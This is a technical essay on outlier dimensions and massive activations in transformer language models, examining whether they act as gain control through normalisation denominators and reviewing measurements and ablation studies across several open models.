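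Many recent models, including OLMo 3 and Qwen 3, normalise the queries and keys again inside each head. This step, called QK-Norm, cancels almost any factor common to a whole query or key, including the gain. The cancellation is incomplete if the outlier contributes to the query directly, because the ordinary coordinates' contribution then shrinks relative to the outlier's.

Tao and colleagues tested how much token-specific key lengths matter by swapping them between texts at the same position while keeping the keys' directions. In models with 190 million parameters, this raised the prediction loss by 0.188 with standard attention and by only 0.00012 with QK-Norm. A gain acting through key length would therefore have almost no effect in a model with QK-Norm. The result does not show that standard models use outliers to control attention, because key lengths reflect more than the gain. Models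 with QK-Norm also perform well without the length information. In the same researchers' comparison at 7 billion parameters, validation loss was 2.90 with QK-Norm and 2.89 with standard attention.

Another softmax produces the model's final prediction. A smaller gain in the last normalisation layer makes that prediction less confident, which is how entropy neurons appear to work. This can reduce the loss when the prediction is wrong, but it doesn't make the correct word stand out more.

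### A constant outlier as a floor under the denominator

The clearest way in which an outlier can suppress noise appears when we compare tokens with each other. Let the outlier have the same size C at every token, and let s be the root mean square of the ordinary coordinates, which we can call the token's content. For large d, the content after RMSNorm has size

s/√(s² + C²/d).

With d = 4096 and C = 128, the term C²/d is 4, so the denominator cannot fall below 2. Content of size 2 comes out at 0.71, and content of size 0.2 at 0.10. Without the outlier, both would come out at 1, so the outlier keeps weak content from being amplified to full size.

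If the weak content is mostly noise, later blocks benefit from the outlier. For a read-out as large as a typical coordinate, with the same bias of −0.3, both tokens give 0.7 without the outlier. With it, the strong token gives 0.41 and the weak one gives 0. Even a linear step can benefit. An attention head that gives the two tokens equal weight receives equal contributions from them without the outlier, but with it the strong token contributes seven times as much. The ratio of signal to interference within each token does not change. If the weak content is a faint but real signal, the floor suppresses that too.

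A constant outlier makes the vector's direction depend on the length of the rest of its content, and normalisation keeps that direction while removing the vector's overall length. For example, if the outlier is a fixed component of 128 along its own axis, content of size 2 per coordinate, with a total length of 128, tilts the vector 45 degrees away from that axis. Content of size 0.2 tilts it by less than 6 degrees.

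The normalisation formulas already contain a small constant, ε, that prevents division by zero. It is usually 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁶, and a constant outlier acts like a much larger ε, equal to 4 in this example. Tao and colleagues prove that when ε is positive, the output still responds to the vector's length, but less and less as the vector grows. They write about queries and keys and not about outliers, but the same derivative applies here:

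(C²/d)/(s² + C²/d)^(3/2).

In the example, it is 0.49 at s = 0.2, 0.18 at s = 2 and 0.0005 at s = 20. The outlier therefore preserves differences in strength only for content up to a few times C/√d. Far above that level, all tokens come out at nearly full size again.

Models of the brain have had such a constant for decades. In divisive normalisation, first proposed to explain responses in the visual cortex, a neuron's response is divided by the combined activity of its neighbours. *Relating sparse and predictive coding to divisive normalization* gives a common form,

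response of neuron i = A·sᵢⁿ/(ρⁿ + Σₖ sₖⁿ),

where sᵢ is the neuron's linear response to the stimulus and A, ρ and n are constants. The constant ρ keeps weak activity weak. With n = 2, A = d and ρ = C, this is exactly the square of an ordinary coordinate after RMSNorm, with the sum running over the ordinary coordinates.

*Normalizing the Normalizers* (Ren, Liao and colleagues, 2016) extended the parallel to artificial networks by writing LayerNorm as divisive normalisation with a constant of zero, then adding a positive constant to the denominator. In a small example with two inputs followed by ReLU, changing the constant moved the response from nearly linear to strongly saturated. Ren and colleagues report that the constant significantly improved performance in both convolutional and recurrent networks, although several of their best variants also included a penalty that encouraged sparse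 activations. These results make it plausible that a network would benefit from a floor on the denominator, and might use an outlier to create one if the architecture does not include it. But the paper did not study transformers or measure interference between features.

### Crowded tokens

A constant floor is less helpful when tokens differ in how many features are active. Suppose k features are active, each with strength 1 and in a random direction in d dimensions. The vector's length is then about √k, and the interference in the read-out of an inactive feature is typically about √(k/d). RMSNorm multiplies both signal and interference by √(d/k), so the interference is typically about 1 however many features are active. The next table compares this with the case with a constant outlier of 32, again for d = 4096.

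| Active features | Signal, no outlier | Interference, no outlier | Signal, outlier of 32 | Interference, outlier of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 8 | 1 | 1.94 | 0.24 |
| 256 | 4 | 1 | 1.79 | 0.45 |
| 1,024 | 2 | 1 | 1.41 | 0.71 |

The ratio of signal to interference in each row is the same with and without the outlier. But without the outlier, a single threshold of about 3 would reject nearly all the interference at every token, because RMSNorm lowers the gain when many features are active. The constant outlier weakens this adjustment. The signal stays steadier in size, but the interference triples between the first row and the last, so a threshold that suits the first row lets much more interference through in the last.

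The 2023 hackathon paper suggested that outlier dimensions might suppress noise in contexts prone to interference. To do this, the outlier would have to be larger at crowded tokens and grow faster there than the rest of the vector. The smaller gain would bring the interference below 1, but it would also reduce the signal by the same factor, and the signal at crowded tokens is already weak. With 1,024 active features, any threshold that removed most of the interference would also remove much of the signal.

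### Learned scales that differ by channel

The same distinction between shrinking everything and filtering selectively exists in neuroscience. In *Sensory noise predicts divisive reshaping of receptive fields*, Chalk, Masset and colleagues (2017) describe a ringing sound that could come from a telephone or a doorbell. If the telephone is also vibrating, a neuron that detects someone at the door should stop responding to the ringing but still respond to a knock. Dividing the neuron's total response by a number cannot achieve this, because it weakens the response to both sounds by the same factor. Each input needs its own divisor before the neuron combines them.

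Chalk and colleagues show that this selective division is right when the noise variance grows in proportion to the signal, as it commonly does in sensory neurons. The best estimate then divides each input by the value that the network's current interpretation predicts for it. RMSNorm divides all channels by the same number, so its division is global.

The learned scale γ multiplies each channel separately, so it can improve the signal-to-interference ratio if interference is concentrated in particular channels. Suppose a signal of 1.0 comes in equal parts from two groups of channels, while 0.4 of the interference comes from the first group and 0.1 from the second. A γ of 0.1 on the first group and 1 on the second reduces the signal to 0.55 and the interference to 0.14, which raises the ratio from 2 to 3.9. If the interference came equally from both groups, the ratio would stay at 2.

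Superposition gives little reason to expect interference to concentrate in a few channels of the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues classify the stream as a representation whose individual channels have no special status, so features and their interference should generally spread over many channels. The gain γ is also fixed after training, so it cannot act on different channels for different inputs.

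A small γ on the outlier's own channel protects the other features from the outlier but does nothing about their interference with each other.

### Mixing between tokens

*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* (ICML 2026) proposes a separate theory, in which attention sinks and outliers (massive activations) together prevent attention from mixing too much information between tokens. In this theory, sinks limit mixing among the other tokens, while massive activations limit mixing between the sink token and the rest.

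The first part resembles gain control inside the softmax. Attention weights add up to 1, so if a sink takes 90%, the other tokens share 10%. Qiu and colleagues note that the vectors sink tokens pass on through attention tend to be unusually small, so the sink mainly shrinks the other tokens' contributions. The proportions among those contributions stay the same. But the main objection does not apply, because the common factor shrinks only the attention block's output and not the residual stream it is added to. Each token therefore keeps more of its own content relative to what it receives.

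The gain formula suggests a mechanism for the second part. In a vector of 4,096 entries, a massive activation of 1,000 shrinks the sink's ordinary coordinates to about 6% of their size, so attention passes on little of their content. Attention also hardly changes the direction of the sink's own vector, because whatever it adds is small beside the massive entries. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) treats this stability as a drawback, since it makes the representations less diverse and constrains later attention. Sun and colleagues instead emphasize their finding that sinks bias individual heads towards nearby tokens.

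An intervention in the ICML paper supports a link between massive activations and the sink token's value vector, which attention passes to other tokens. When massive activations were fully suppressed, removing this vector could bring the attention sinks back. This suggests that massive activations normally help to keep the vector harmless, so a model without it can do without them. Massive activations do not reduce interference between features within ordinary tokens, because they do not enter those tokens' denominators.

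## Measurements of released models: large channels and their learned scales

To calculate the gain, we need the width of a token's vector, the size of its large coordinates and the typical size of the rest. Anyone can measure all three in a model with public weights, but most surveys focus on the largest values, so we usually have to estimate the gain from partial figures.

### Where the large channels are

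Qiu and colleagues ran the same texts through four pre-norm models and averaged each channel's absolute value over all tokens, layers and texts. When they sorted the channels by this average, the plots for all four models had a stripe at the edge, produced by outliers that stay in the same channel for nearly every token.

| Model | Massive activations | Fixed-channel outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Above 1,000 at the first token, in channels 1806 and 1423 | Channel 1423 |
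| DeepSeek-V3 | Present | Present |
| Qwen3-Next | None prominent, largest value 38.5 | Channel 1572 |
| GPT-OSS | None seen on real tokens | Present |

Qwen3-Next and GPT-OSS suggest that fixed-channel outliers do not depend on massive activations, but the evidence from GPT-OSS is in doubt. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) recorded the largest values in 24 open models on 5,000 texts and found a coordinate with a value of 43,008 in GPT-OSS-20B. The peak stays high over a long run of layers, so averaging over layers would not have hidden it. Qiu and colleagues refer only to "GPT-OSS", which comes in two sizes, so the two teams may have studied different models.

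The evidence on Qwen3-Next is firmer, because Chen and colleagues found comparatively low peaks in Qwen3.5, a later generation of the same family. Three of the four Qwen3.5 models did not meet the usual criterion for massive activations, which requires a value above 100 and roughly 1,000 times the median of its vector. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced this criterion in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. They also counted fixed-channel outliers in Llama 2, which they defined as channels that repeatedly exceeded 6.0 across layers, tokens and texts. They found 10 in the 7B model and 25 in the 13B model, and none of these channels had massive activations. In Qwen3-235B-A22B, by contrast, both kinds of outlier occur in channel 1423.

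*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports large values at every token in the Pythia, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 families, and these values increase with model size. The paper calls them massive activations, but values present at every token are closer to fixed-channel outliers.

Which channels become large seems to depend on chance during training. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) compared three versions of the language model Pythia-410m that differ only in their random seed. The three largest channels at the sink token were different in every version. In the version they followed through training, these channels were the three largest by about step 4,000 of 143,000 and remained so.

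### How much the large values shrink the rest

The next table combines published values with each model's width. It treats the ordinary coordinates as roughly normally distributed, so their root mean square is about 1.5 times their median absolute value. The last column gives their size after RMSNorm as a percentage of their size without the outlier. The Llama figures come from Sun, Chen and colleagues, and the others come from Chen and colleagues.

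| Model | Width | Largest coordinates | Median coordinate | Size left to the ordinary coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4,096 | 2,622 and 1,547 | 0.2 | 0.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2,880 | 43,008 | 5.94 | 1.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | 17,664 | 3.14 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2,048 | 1,512 | 0.578 | 2.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 5,120 | 35,328 | 12.4 | 3.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 5,120 | 167 | 0.225 | 14% |
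| Qwen3.5-9B | 4,096 | 956 | 3.42 | 32% |

These are rough estimates for one token at one layer of each model. Qwen3.5-27B reaches its highest value, about 1,850, elsewhere. Further large channels at the same token would lower the percentages, and a few moderately large ordinary coordinates would raise them. The median for Llama 2 7B covers a whole short text, while the other medians cover only the one token. Even so, the shrinkage at such tokens is clearly severe in most of these models.

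The size of the peak alone does not reliably indicate the gain. Chen and colleagues stress that the peak in Qwen3-32B is 23 times that in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its feed-forward weights for each token. This difference matters for low-precision arithmetic. But the median coordinate in Qwen3-32B is also 21 times larger, so the other coordinates shrink by a similar factor in both models. In the table, the outlier in Qwen3.5-9B is almost six times as large as the one in Qwen3.5-27B, yet it shrinks the other coordinates less.

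Qiu and colleagues do not give typical coordinate sizes for Qwen3-235B-A22B or Qwen3-Next, so we use values from related models. Qwen3-235B-A22B has 4,096 channels, and two values above 1,000 make the first token's denominator at least 22. If its ordinary coordinates are as large as those in Qwen3-30B-A3B, their normalized size is at most 4% of what it would be without the two large values. Their root mean square would have to be about 13 for that figure to reach 50%.

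Qwen3-Next has 2,048 channels. The Qwen3.5 model closest to it in design, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, has a median coordinate of 0.72 at its peak token, which implies a root mean square of about 1.1. If Qwen3-Next's ordinary coordinates are that size, a value of 38.5 in one channel would shrink them by about a fifth after normalization. Since 38.5 is the largest value anywhere in the network, the effect is probably weaker at most tokens, unless other channels add to it or the ordinary coordinates are much smaller.

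McClendon and colleagues directly measured the outliers' share of the squared length in Pythia-410m. At the sink token, the three largest channels held 55% of it at training step 16,000 and 99% at the end of training. By the formula √(1 − r²), where r² is this share, the ordinary coordinates are about 67% and 10% of the size they would otherwise have.

Most of these figures concern the few tokens with massive activations. To judge whether outliers control the gain across a whole text, we would need the same share at ordinary tokens. As a rough calculation for Llama 2 7B, if the ordinary coordinates have a root mean square of 0.3, a single fixed-channel outlier of size 6 shrinks them by 5%, and ten of that size shrink them by 29%. The true values could be larger, since 6 is only the threshold that Sun, Chen and colleagues used, but the ten channels may not all be large at the same token. An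 effect of this size would be noticeable but far weaker than the one at the first token.

### How the outliers change with depth

In 2026, Sun and colleagues traced massive activations through Llama and Qwen models. These activations rise abruptly, stay almost level and then disappear. They rise at block 4 of 64 in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and in every model the blocks that cancel them lie in the last 7% of the network. In between, individual blocks typically change the affected channels by amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the massive activations.

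Raman, Sharma and Zhang (2025), in *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models*, found the same cancellation in other models. In Llama 3.1 8B, an early layer writes −300.5 into channel 788 at the first token, and the last layer writes +299.75. In Llama 2 13B, the early value is −1,211, and the last two layers nearly cancel it by writing +415 and +824 into the same channel.

Chen and colleagues found a different pattern in Qwen3.5 and the Gemma models, where the peak grows gradually and often reaches its maximum in the later layers.

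Sun and colleagues attribute the abrupt rise to the feed-forward block, which multiplies two linear projections of the same input, so its output can grow with the square of the input's component along a particular direction. The affected channels all respond to nearly the same direction, so a token that points that way makes them all large together, in fixed proportions. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention acts on it as a fixed linear map that moves it towards this direction. As a result, more than 98% of vocabulary items develop massive activations when placed first.

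Because of these fixed proportions, the normalised vectors of such tokens are nearly identical in Llama 2 7B. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* reports similar stability in Qwen3-4B, where the affected token's vector keeps nearly the same length and direction through the middle layers and across texts from different tasks.

The size of the outliers is also stable. Over 100 texts, Sun, Chen and colleagues measured the largest coordinate in Llama 2 7B at 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, or 5.5%. In Llama 2 13B the variation was 1.1%. When an outlier makes up nearly all of a vector's length, the gain varies by about the same percentage, so the gain at these tokens is close to constant. It should vary more if the network adjusted it to the amount of interference in each text.

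### Learned scales on the outlier channels

If an outlier serves only to set the denominator, we expect the learned scale γ to be small on its channel. The clearest example comes from a model that Qiu and colleagues trained themselves, where they found a γ of 0.004 on channel 304, which is large at nearly every token. In most other channels γ stays close to 1, but in channel 304 it differs from 1 in every layer.

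McClendon and colleagues found a much milder reduction in their own 51-million-parameter LayerNorm model. On the channel with the largest massive activation, γ started near 1.0 and ended at 0.69, while the median over all channels was about 1.25. The eight largest channels all had reduced γ, between about 0.65 and 0.84, and γ generally fell as a channel's magnitude rose.

A γ of 0.69 roughly halves the outlier's contribution relative to a channel with the median γ. With 512 channels, the outlier can still reach 22.6 × 0.69 = 15.6 in the layer's output, which is enough to dominate the input to the next block. Outliers of this kind may need to stay large after normalisation, because under the 2026 account by Sun and colleagues they must supply attention with a constant vector. The tiny γ reported by Qiu and colleagues applies to a fixed-channel outlier, where such a constant is less obviously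 useful. But the two models also differ in size, architecture and type of normalisation, so we cannot attribute the difference in γ to the type of outlier.

Dong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining*, compared γ in released models. They found values mostly above 1 in models with standard attention and below 1 in models with linear attention, and larger values in Qwen3-0.6B than in Qwen3-30B-A3B. In Qwen3-Next the values were generally below 1, but this result needs care because the model's published code stores each scale as a difference from 1, so a plot of the stored numbers would lie below 1 even if the true scales did not. A γ above 1 on the ordinary channels could partly offset the shrinkage that outliers cause, but Dong and colleagues describe the distribution over all channels and do not separate those with outliers.

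A small γ on a large channel fits the gain-control hypothesis, but it also has a simpler explanation. Even if the outlier arose for an unrelated reason, for example as a by-product of the optimiser, and had no useful effect on the gain, training would still tend to lower γ on its channel, because a large, uninformative input would disturb the next block. In McClendon and colleagues' model, γ falls gradually as channel magnitude rises. This fits the simpler explanation well, since it looks like a general evening-out of channel sizes.

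Both explanations predict a correlation between outlier size and γ, so even a strong correlation could not show which is right. A better test is to change the denominator while leaving the outlier's direct contribution alone. The network's predictions should get worse if it relies on the gain, but should suffer little or even improve if γ only protects the next block from a nuisance.

Finding a large channel without a small γ would not be strong evidence against gain control either, because the weight matrix after the normalisation can suppress the channel just as well. A complete measurement would therefore combine γ with the weights applied to that channel.

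### Channels that the learned scale enlarges

The learned scale can also produce outliers. Raman and colleagues counted a channel as an outlier if its mean was more than four standard deviations above the average of the whole activation matrix and its values varied little between tokens. In every model they tested, these channels first appeared at the normalisation before the first attention block, where their number rose sharply in LLaMA-13B.

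Raman and colleagues then examined the two steps of the normalisation separately and found that multiplying by γ added outlier channels, while dividing by the denominator did not. This follows from the formula, which divides all channels of a token by the same number, so only γ can raise one channel above the others. When they replaced the responsible entries of γ with the average entry or with zero, the number of outlier channels fell.

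The model's predictions depend on these unusual entries. In Llama 3.2 3B, replacing every γ entry more than four standard deviations from the mean raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 7.8 to 11.4. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen entries raised it only to 7.9. With a threshold of two standard deviations, perplexity rose to 61.9 when the unusual entries were replaced and to 8.0 when random ones were.

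Unlike the outliers in the gain-control hypothesis, these arise after the division, so they cannot affect the denominator of the layer that creates them. In a pre-norm model, the normalised copy also does not go back into the residual stream. A large γ that strengthens one channel for the next block is therefore compatible with a small γ that keeps a large residual-stream value in another channel from dominating that block's input.

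An enlarged channel can still affect later denominators indirectly. Sun and colleagues found that the embeddings of delimiters such as full stops and line breaks point in nearly the same direction as γ, so these tokens come out of the early normalisation layers unusually large. Some attention heads then make them attend mostly to themselves, as the first token must. They then develop massive activations in the same way as the first token, and these activations enter the denominators of later layers.

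### Large channels in the last layer

Some outliers have a function unrelated to gain. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) studied eight models on 50,000 passages from Wikipedia. They looked for last-layer channels whose typical absolute value was among the largest 1% of all values in that layer. Each model had 4 to 38 such channels, out of several thousand.

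In five of the eight models, these channels push the prediction towards common words. When Macocco and colleagues set the 36 such channels in Pythia-12b to zero, for example, the model's accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 43.0% to 34.3%, and the number of different tokens it predicted rose from 7,504 to 11,116. When they kept only these 36 channels, the model predicted 195 different tokens, most often "the". Setting the same number of randomly chosen channels to zero changed accuracy by no more than 0.1 percentage points in any model.

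The push towards common words is nearly constant. When Pythia-12b correctly predicts a rarer word such as "States", the outlier channels still favour "the", but the remaining channels outweigh them. The outliers therefore act like a built-in estimate of word frequency, which the rest of the vector corrects using context.

The evidence on γ supports the same conclusion. In Pythia-12b, 16 of the 52 unusually large scales in the final normalisation layer fall on outlier channels, as do 20 of its 39 unusually large biases. The final layer amplifies these channels, whereas we would expect it to suppress them if their only function were to set the denominator.

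Macocco and colleagues ablated the channels after the final normalisation, setting to zero the values that the output matrix multiplies directly. This leaves the denominator unchanged, so the loss of accuracy must come from the channels' direct contribution to the prediction, not from a change in the gain. The experiment does not show whether the same channels also affect the gain, since a channel that is large after γ and the bias are applied may have been unremarkable before the division.

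The frequent-word account does not fit OPT-13b or Gemma-9b, where removing the outlier channels hardly affects accuracy. It also does not fit StableLM-12b, where removing them does great harm but the channels favour no particular common words. The account explains little about the middle of the network, because most last-layer outliers are not outliers in earlier layers. Channels such as 1572 in Qwen3-Next, which stand out when averaged over all layers, need a different explanation.

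## Ablations in trained models: separating the denominator from the coordinate's own contribution

An ablation changes part of a trained network's activations to measure how much its predictions worsen. The simplest ablation of an outlier coordinate sets it to zero. This removes whatever the outlier itself contributed to the next block, but it also shrinks the denominator, so every other coordinate comes out larger. A drop in performance could come from either change.

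### Three ways to ablate an outlier

The table shows the options for a vector of 4,096 entries, with one outlier of 1,000 and the other coordinates of size 1. It gives values after division and before γ is applied.

| Ablation | Outlier | Ordinary coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.9 | 0.064 |
| Set the outlier to zero and recompute the denominator | 0 | 1 |
| Set the outlier to zero and hold the denominator | 0 | 0.064 |
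| Keep the outlier but leave it out of the denominator | 1,000 | 1 |

If a network used the outlier only to set the gain, deleting the outlier should do almost no harm if we hold the denominator fixed, but should do harm if we recompute the denominator. If the network used only the outlier's direct contribution, both deletions should do similar harm.

The last row is meant to change only the gain, but taken literally it also enlarges the outlier's own output almost 16-fold, far above the usual ceiling of 64. A cleaner version would keep the outlier's normalised value at 63.9 and enlarge only the other coordinates. If that version harmed the model, it would show that the network depends on its usual gain, but not that the outlier exists in order to set it. Because later layers are nonlinear, the harm from the two separate changes need not add up to the harm from ordinary deletion.

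The choice of denominator also affects the results of ablating other components. *Self-repair* is the tendency of later components to compensate for a deleted one, and *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports that setting an attention head's output to zero changes the length of the residual stream more than other kinds of replacement. Removing a single head in the last layer can shorten the stream by about 5%. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) estimates each head's effect on the score of the correct next word in GPT-2 Small, once with the original final denominator and once with a recomputed one. The two estimates differed, on average, by about half the size of the effect.

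The denominator can also be held fixed throughout a network. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) did this in GPT-2 Small to study backup heads, which respond more strongly when other heads are missing. It recorded every LayerNorm denominator in the intact model and reused those values after deleting certain heads. The known backup heads kept 81% of their increase in response, so rescaling accounted for only about a fifth of it.

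### Entropy neurons

The best test that holds the denominator fixed concerns neurons, not outlier coordinates. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studied entropy neurons, which sit in the last feed-forward block. Each neuron adds a fixed vector of output weights, scaled by the neuron's activation, to the residual stream. The residual stream then passes through only the final normalisation and the output matrix, which converts it into a prediction score for every word in the vocabulary.

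Entropy neurons have unusually large output weights, but the output matrix turns these weights into nearly the same score for every word, and adding the same amount to every score does not change the prediction. Because training penalises large weights, Stolfo and colleagues suspected that these neurons were useful in another way, by acting through the denominator.

To test this, they replaced a neuron's activation nᵢ with its average n̄ᵢ. If wᵢ is the neuron's vector of output weights, the final residual vector x becomes

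x′ = x + (n̄ᵢ − nᵢ)wᵢ.

They then computed the model's prediction loss in two ways:

- For the total effect, they normalised x′ with its own denominator, σ(x′).
- For the direct effect, they normalised x′ with the original denominator, σ(x).

Each effect is the average absolute change in loss from the intact model. The quantity 1 − direct/total serves as the share of the total effect that passes through the denominator.

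Stolfo and colleagues ran this test on six entropy neurons from GPT-2 Small and 100 randomly chosen neurons, using 25,600 tokens of web text. The total and direct effects differed substantially for the entropy neurons but not significantly for the random ones. For some entropy neurons, the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total.

This is possible because the output matrix barely responds to some directions in the residual stream. GPT-2 Small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, and a singular value decomposition of the matrix sorts perpendicular directions by how strongly the matrix responds to them. The response drops almost to zero after about the 755th direction. The entropy neurons write almost entirely into the remaining directions, which form a near-null space. This makes the residual vector longer with almost no direct effect on the scores. The added length raises the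 denominator, which shrinks the contribution of everything else to the scores by a common factor.

A uniform gain leaves ratios unchanged, so we expect it to change the model's confidence but leave its ranking of words nearly the same. Stolfo and colleagues found this in Llama 2 7B, where ablating such neurons on 4,000 tokens changed the prediction's entropy, a measure of uncertainty, but rarely changed the top word. In GPT-2, the ranking can shift slightly even if the null space is perfect, because the final LayerNorm adds its learned offset β after the division, so the gain does not scale β.

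The denominator accounts for about 80% of the effect of entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% in Pythia and Gemma. Dropout, which randomly sets activations to zero during training, may contribute to the difference. Of two otherwise identical versions of Pythia-160m, the one trained with dropout had a more pronounced near-null space.

These neurons also adjust the gain to the context. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small sequences of 100 tokens followed by an exact copy. During the copy, the model becomes very confident and entropy neuron 2378 in the last layer becomes more active. When they capped this neuron at its average from the first half of the sequence, the entropy of the prediction fell by up to 70%. The same cap lowered entropy by up to 20% in natural text with repeated phrases. Disabling the attention heads that detect repetition also lowered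 the neuron's activity, so the network evidently computes when to raise the denominator. The neuron slightly increases the loss when the model is right, but prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong.

This is strong evidence that a trained transformer can use the denominator to regulate scale. But the example comes from the last layer, where the gain controls the confidence of a softmax. It does not involve interference between features, and the neurons need not add a large value to any single coordinate.

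### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

If entropy neurons act through the denominator, they should have no effect in a model whose denominator never changes. Baroni and colleagues made such models from all four sizes of GPT-2. They fine-tuned each model for 300 to 800 steps while replacing the standard deviation in one LayerNorm at a time with a constant, its average over tokens.

Replacing the activations of the three strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium with their averages clearly changed the loss of the original model but had no effect on the version without LayerNorm. The effect was much weaker than in the original in a control model that had the same amount of fine-tuning but kept its LayerNorms. Fine-tuning therefore explains part of the decline, but the effect disappeared completely only when the denominator was constant.

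The models without LayerNorm were also overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, the average prediction entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53. We would expect this if the entropy neurons no longer worked, although Baroni and colleagues suspect that other causes also contributed to the size of the change.

The experiment also indicates how much a transformer needs token-specific gain in general. GPT-2 depends on its denominators as trained, but it can learn to do almost as well with constant ones. Removing every LayerNorm at once damaged the models beyond repair, but models fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm had a loss only 0.03 to 0.10 higher than the best version with it on a filtered set of varied texts. Longer fine-tuning did not close the gap.

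The large first-token vectors disappeared too. In the original GPT-2 Medium, the length of the first token's vector rises from about 500 to 3,600, mainly in layer 3. Without LayerNorm, it stayed between about 300 and 500. Training included a penalty on differences in scale between tokens, but Baroni and colleagues saw the same change without it. The large values may have disappeared because they were no longer useful once they couldn't affect a denominator, or because they had become disruptive, since a constant divisor would pass them to the next block at full size. Attention sinks mostly remained, as the share of heads that gave the first token at least 30% of their attention fell only from 55% to 45%.

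### Setting massive activations to zero or to their mean

Sun, Chen and colleagues ablated true outlier coordinates in Llama 2 by changing the massive activations once, at the layer where they first appear, and letting the rest of the network run normally. The accuracy in the table is an average over five sets of multiple-choice questions, where guessing would give about 40%.

| Model | Massive activations | WikiText perplexity | Accuracy |
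|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| | Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% |
| | Set to their mean | 5.47 | 68.94% |
| Llama 2 13B | Unchanged | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| | Set to zero | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| | Set to their mean | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Setting as few as four massive activations to zero ruined the performance of Llama 2 7B, while zeroing the same number of median-sized coordinates did no harm. However, median-sized coordinates contribute little directly and hardly affect the denominator, so this control cannot show whether the damage came from losing the massive activations' own contribution or from changing the denominator. By the earlier rough estimate for this model, deleting the massive activations could make the first token's other coordinates more than 100 times larger after normalization.

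The mean replacement is more informative because it removes only the variation between texts, while keeping the average direct contribution and, very nearly, the average denominator. Performance did not change, so that variation is not important to Llama 2's performance. This is evidence against the idea that massive activations adjust the gain to each text, but they could still provide a constant gain, a constant bias or both. In contrast, replacing the activations of entropy neurons with their mean did change the loss.

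Setting the learned scale γ to zero on one channel removes that channel's output without changing the layer's denominator, so it tests the channel's direct contribution separately. Sun, Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which zeroing unusually large LayerNorm weights in GPT-2 and Llama 2 13B made performance collapse. In Llama 2 13B, the weight belongs to channel 2100, one of the two channels with massive activations. This suggests that the channel's direct contribution matters, although changing γ affects every token, not only the first.

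Other ablations show that large coordinates matter but don't establish why. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports that, in a sample of eight sequences, fixing the three largest channels at zero or at their median throughout the network raised the loss in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 3 8B. In video-generating transformers, *Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations* reports that erasing massive activations strengthened the output of both residual branches at the selected tokens, while amplifying them progressively weakened it. Both effects are in the direction the gain formula predicts, but the edits also changed the outliers' direct contribution.

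*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* compares ways of masking the first token's input to attention in a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B. Masking the largest coordinates reduced accuracy on the science questions of ARC-Challenge from 86.7% to 29.1%, close to guessing. Masking the channels with the largest γ raised it slightly, to 87.5%. Random masking lowered it to 57.5%, but the masks covered a tenth of all channels, so some may have included an outlier. The mask could come before or after the division under the paper's equations, so these results do not isolate the gain either.

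### Removing parts of the layer where massive activations arise

The same paper describes an ablation of the normalisation layer itself in Qwen3-4B, where massive activations appear at layer 7. When the researchers removed layer 7's feed-forward block, large values still emerged in the middle of the network but faded in deeper layers. When they kept the block and removed the RMSNorm before it, the massive activations lasted through the network but were much smaller.

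The paper concludes that the feed-forward block generates and sustains the massive activations and that RMSNorm regulates their size. The claim about the feed-forward block is only partly convincing, because large values also appeared without it, so some other component must have produced them. At layer 7, the RMSNorm output has a much larger norm for the first token than for the rest. Dividing by the RMS gives every token the same norm, so the difference must come from γ. Consistent with this, the first token's output is concentrated in channels where γ is large.

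This ablation removes the division and γ together to study how outliers arise. It doesn't test whether later layers use the change in gain that outliers cause.

### A held-denominator test on massive activations

Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, tested outlier coordinates while holding the normalization denominator fixed. They studied models that alternate ordinary attention with linear attention, where massive activations at the first token tend to peak just before each ordinary attention layer.

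For each text, Su and colleagues found the four largest coordinates of the first token at the input to every ordinary attention layer, and set them to zero. If P denotes this deletion and R(x) the root mean square of x, the two versions of the test give the layer the outputs

recomputed denominator: γ ⊙ Px/R(Px)

held denominator: γ ⊙ Px/R(x).

The test covered two models, with 512 prompts per model from four tasks that require finding information in a text. The table gives the average accuracy.

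| Model | Intact | Zeroed, denominator recomputed | Zeroed, denominator held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340 million parameters | 28.9% | 4.5% | 15.2% |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 47.1% | 28.9% | 22.3% |

Both models still lost about half their accuracy when the denominator was held fixed, so the direct contribution of these coordinates matters. In the smaller model, holding the denominator fixed recovered 44% of the lost accuracy, which suggests that much of the damage came from enlarging the first token's other coordinates. In the larger model, however, holding it fixed made the damage worse.

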